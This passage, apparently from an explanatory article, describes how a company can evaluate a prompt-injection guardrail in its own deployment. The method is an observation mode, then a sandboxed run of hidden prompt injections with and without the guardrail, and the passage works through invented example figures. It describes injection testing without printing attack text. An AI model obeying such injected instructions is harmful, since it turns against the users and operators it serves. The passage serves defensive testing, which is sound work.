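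AMTSO's standard doesn't settle such choices. John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, says the first question to ask when results vary widely is whether the tester applied the method equally to every product. Equal treatment matters, but a lab could apply an irrelevant set of attacks equally to 12 products. Openness can matter more than independence here. Li and colleagues published their counts, so anyone can see that DKnownAI Guard ranked first for letting harmless inputs through with 150, against 149 for Amazon's guardrail.

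### Testing in the buyer's own deployment

SecureIQLab disclaims all warranties about how its results apply to "unique user environments", and every customer's environment is unique. A buyer can run a fairly small test to find out how a guardrail works in their own environment.

The buyer can start by running the guardrail in observation mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Suppose a company's assistant receives 20,000 prompts a week. Over two weeks, the guardrail flags 60 of the 40,000 prompts, and two people read all 60 and find two attacks and 58 harmless prompts. The false-positive rate is about 0.15%, which the company has measured on its own traffic without having to guess how common attacks are. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them will take two and a half hours a week.

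Observation mode doesn't show how many attacks the guardrail missed, because nobody knows which of the other 39,940 prompts were malicious. To measure that, the company sets up a copy of the assistant with its own documents and permissions, and runs the 200 hidden prompt injections it planned at the start. It should run them with the guardrail off as well as on, since the model may resist many of them without the guardrail.

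| | Attacks | Flagged by the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Model resists without the guardrail | 170 | 166 |
| Attack succeeds without the guardrail | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 190 |

In this invented result, the guardrail detects 95% of attacks and passes the test, missing 10 attacks when 12 misses were allowed. But most of the attacks it catches would have failed anyway. It stops 24 of the 30 that would have worked, or 80%, which cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 3%. That is still a large improvement, and the company can compare it with the guardrail's price and the two and a half hours a week.

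If the guardrail is a cloud service, the vendor's servers have now received all 200 attacks. The company should write 250 attacks at the start and hold back 50 to retest the next time the model, the guardrail or its settings change.
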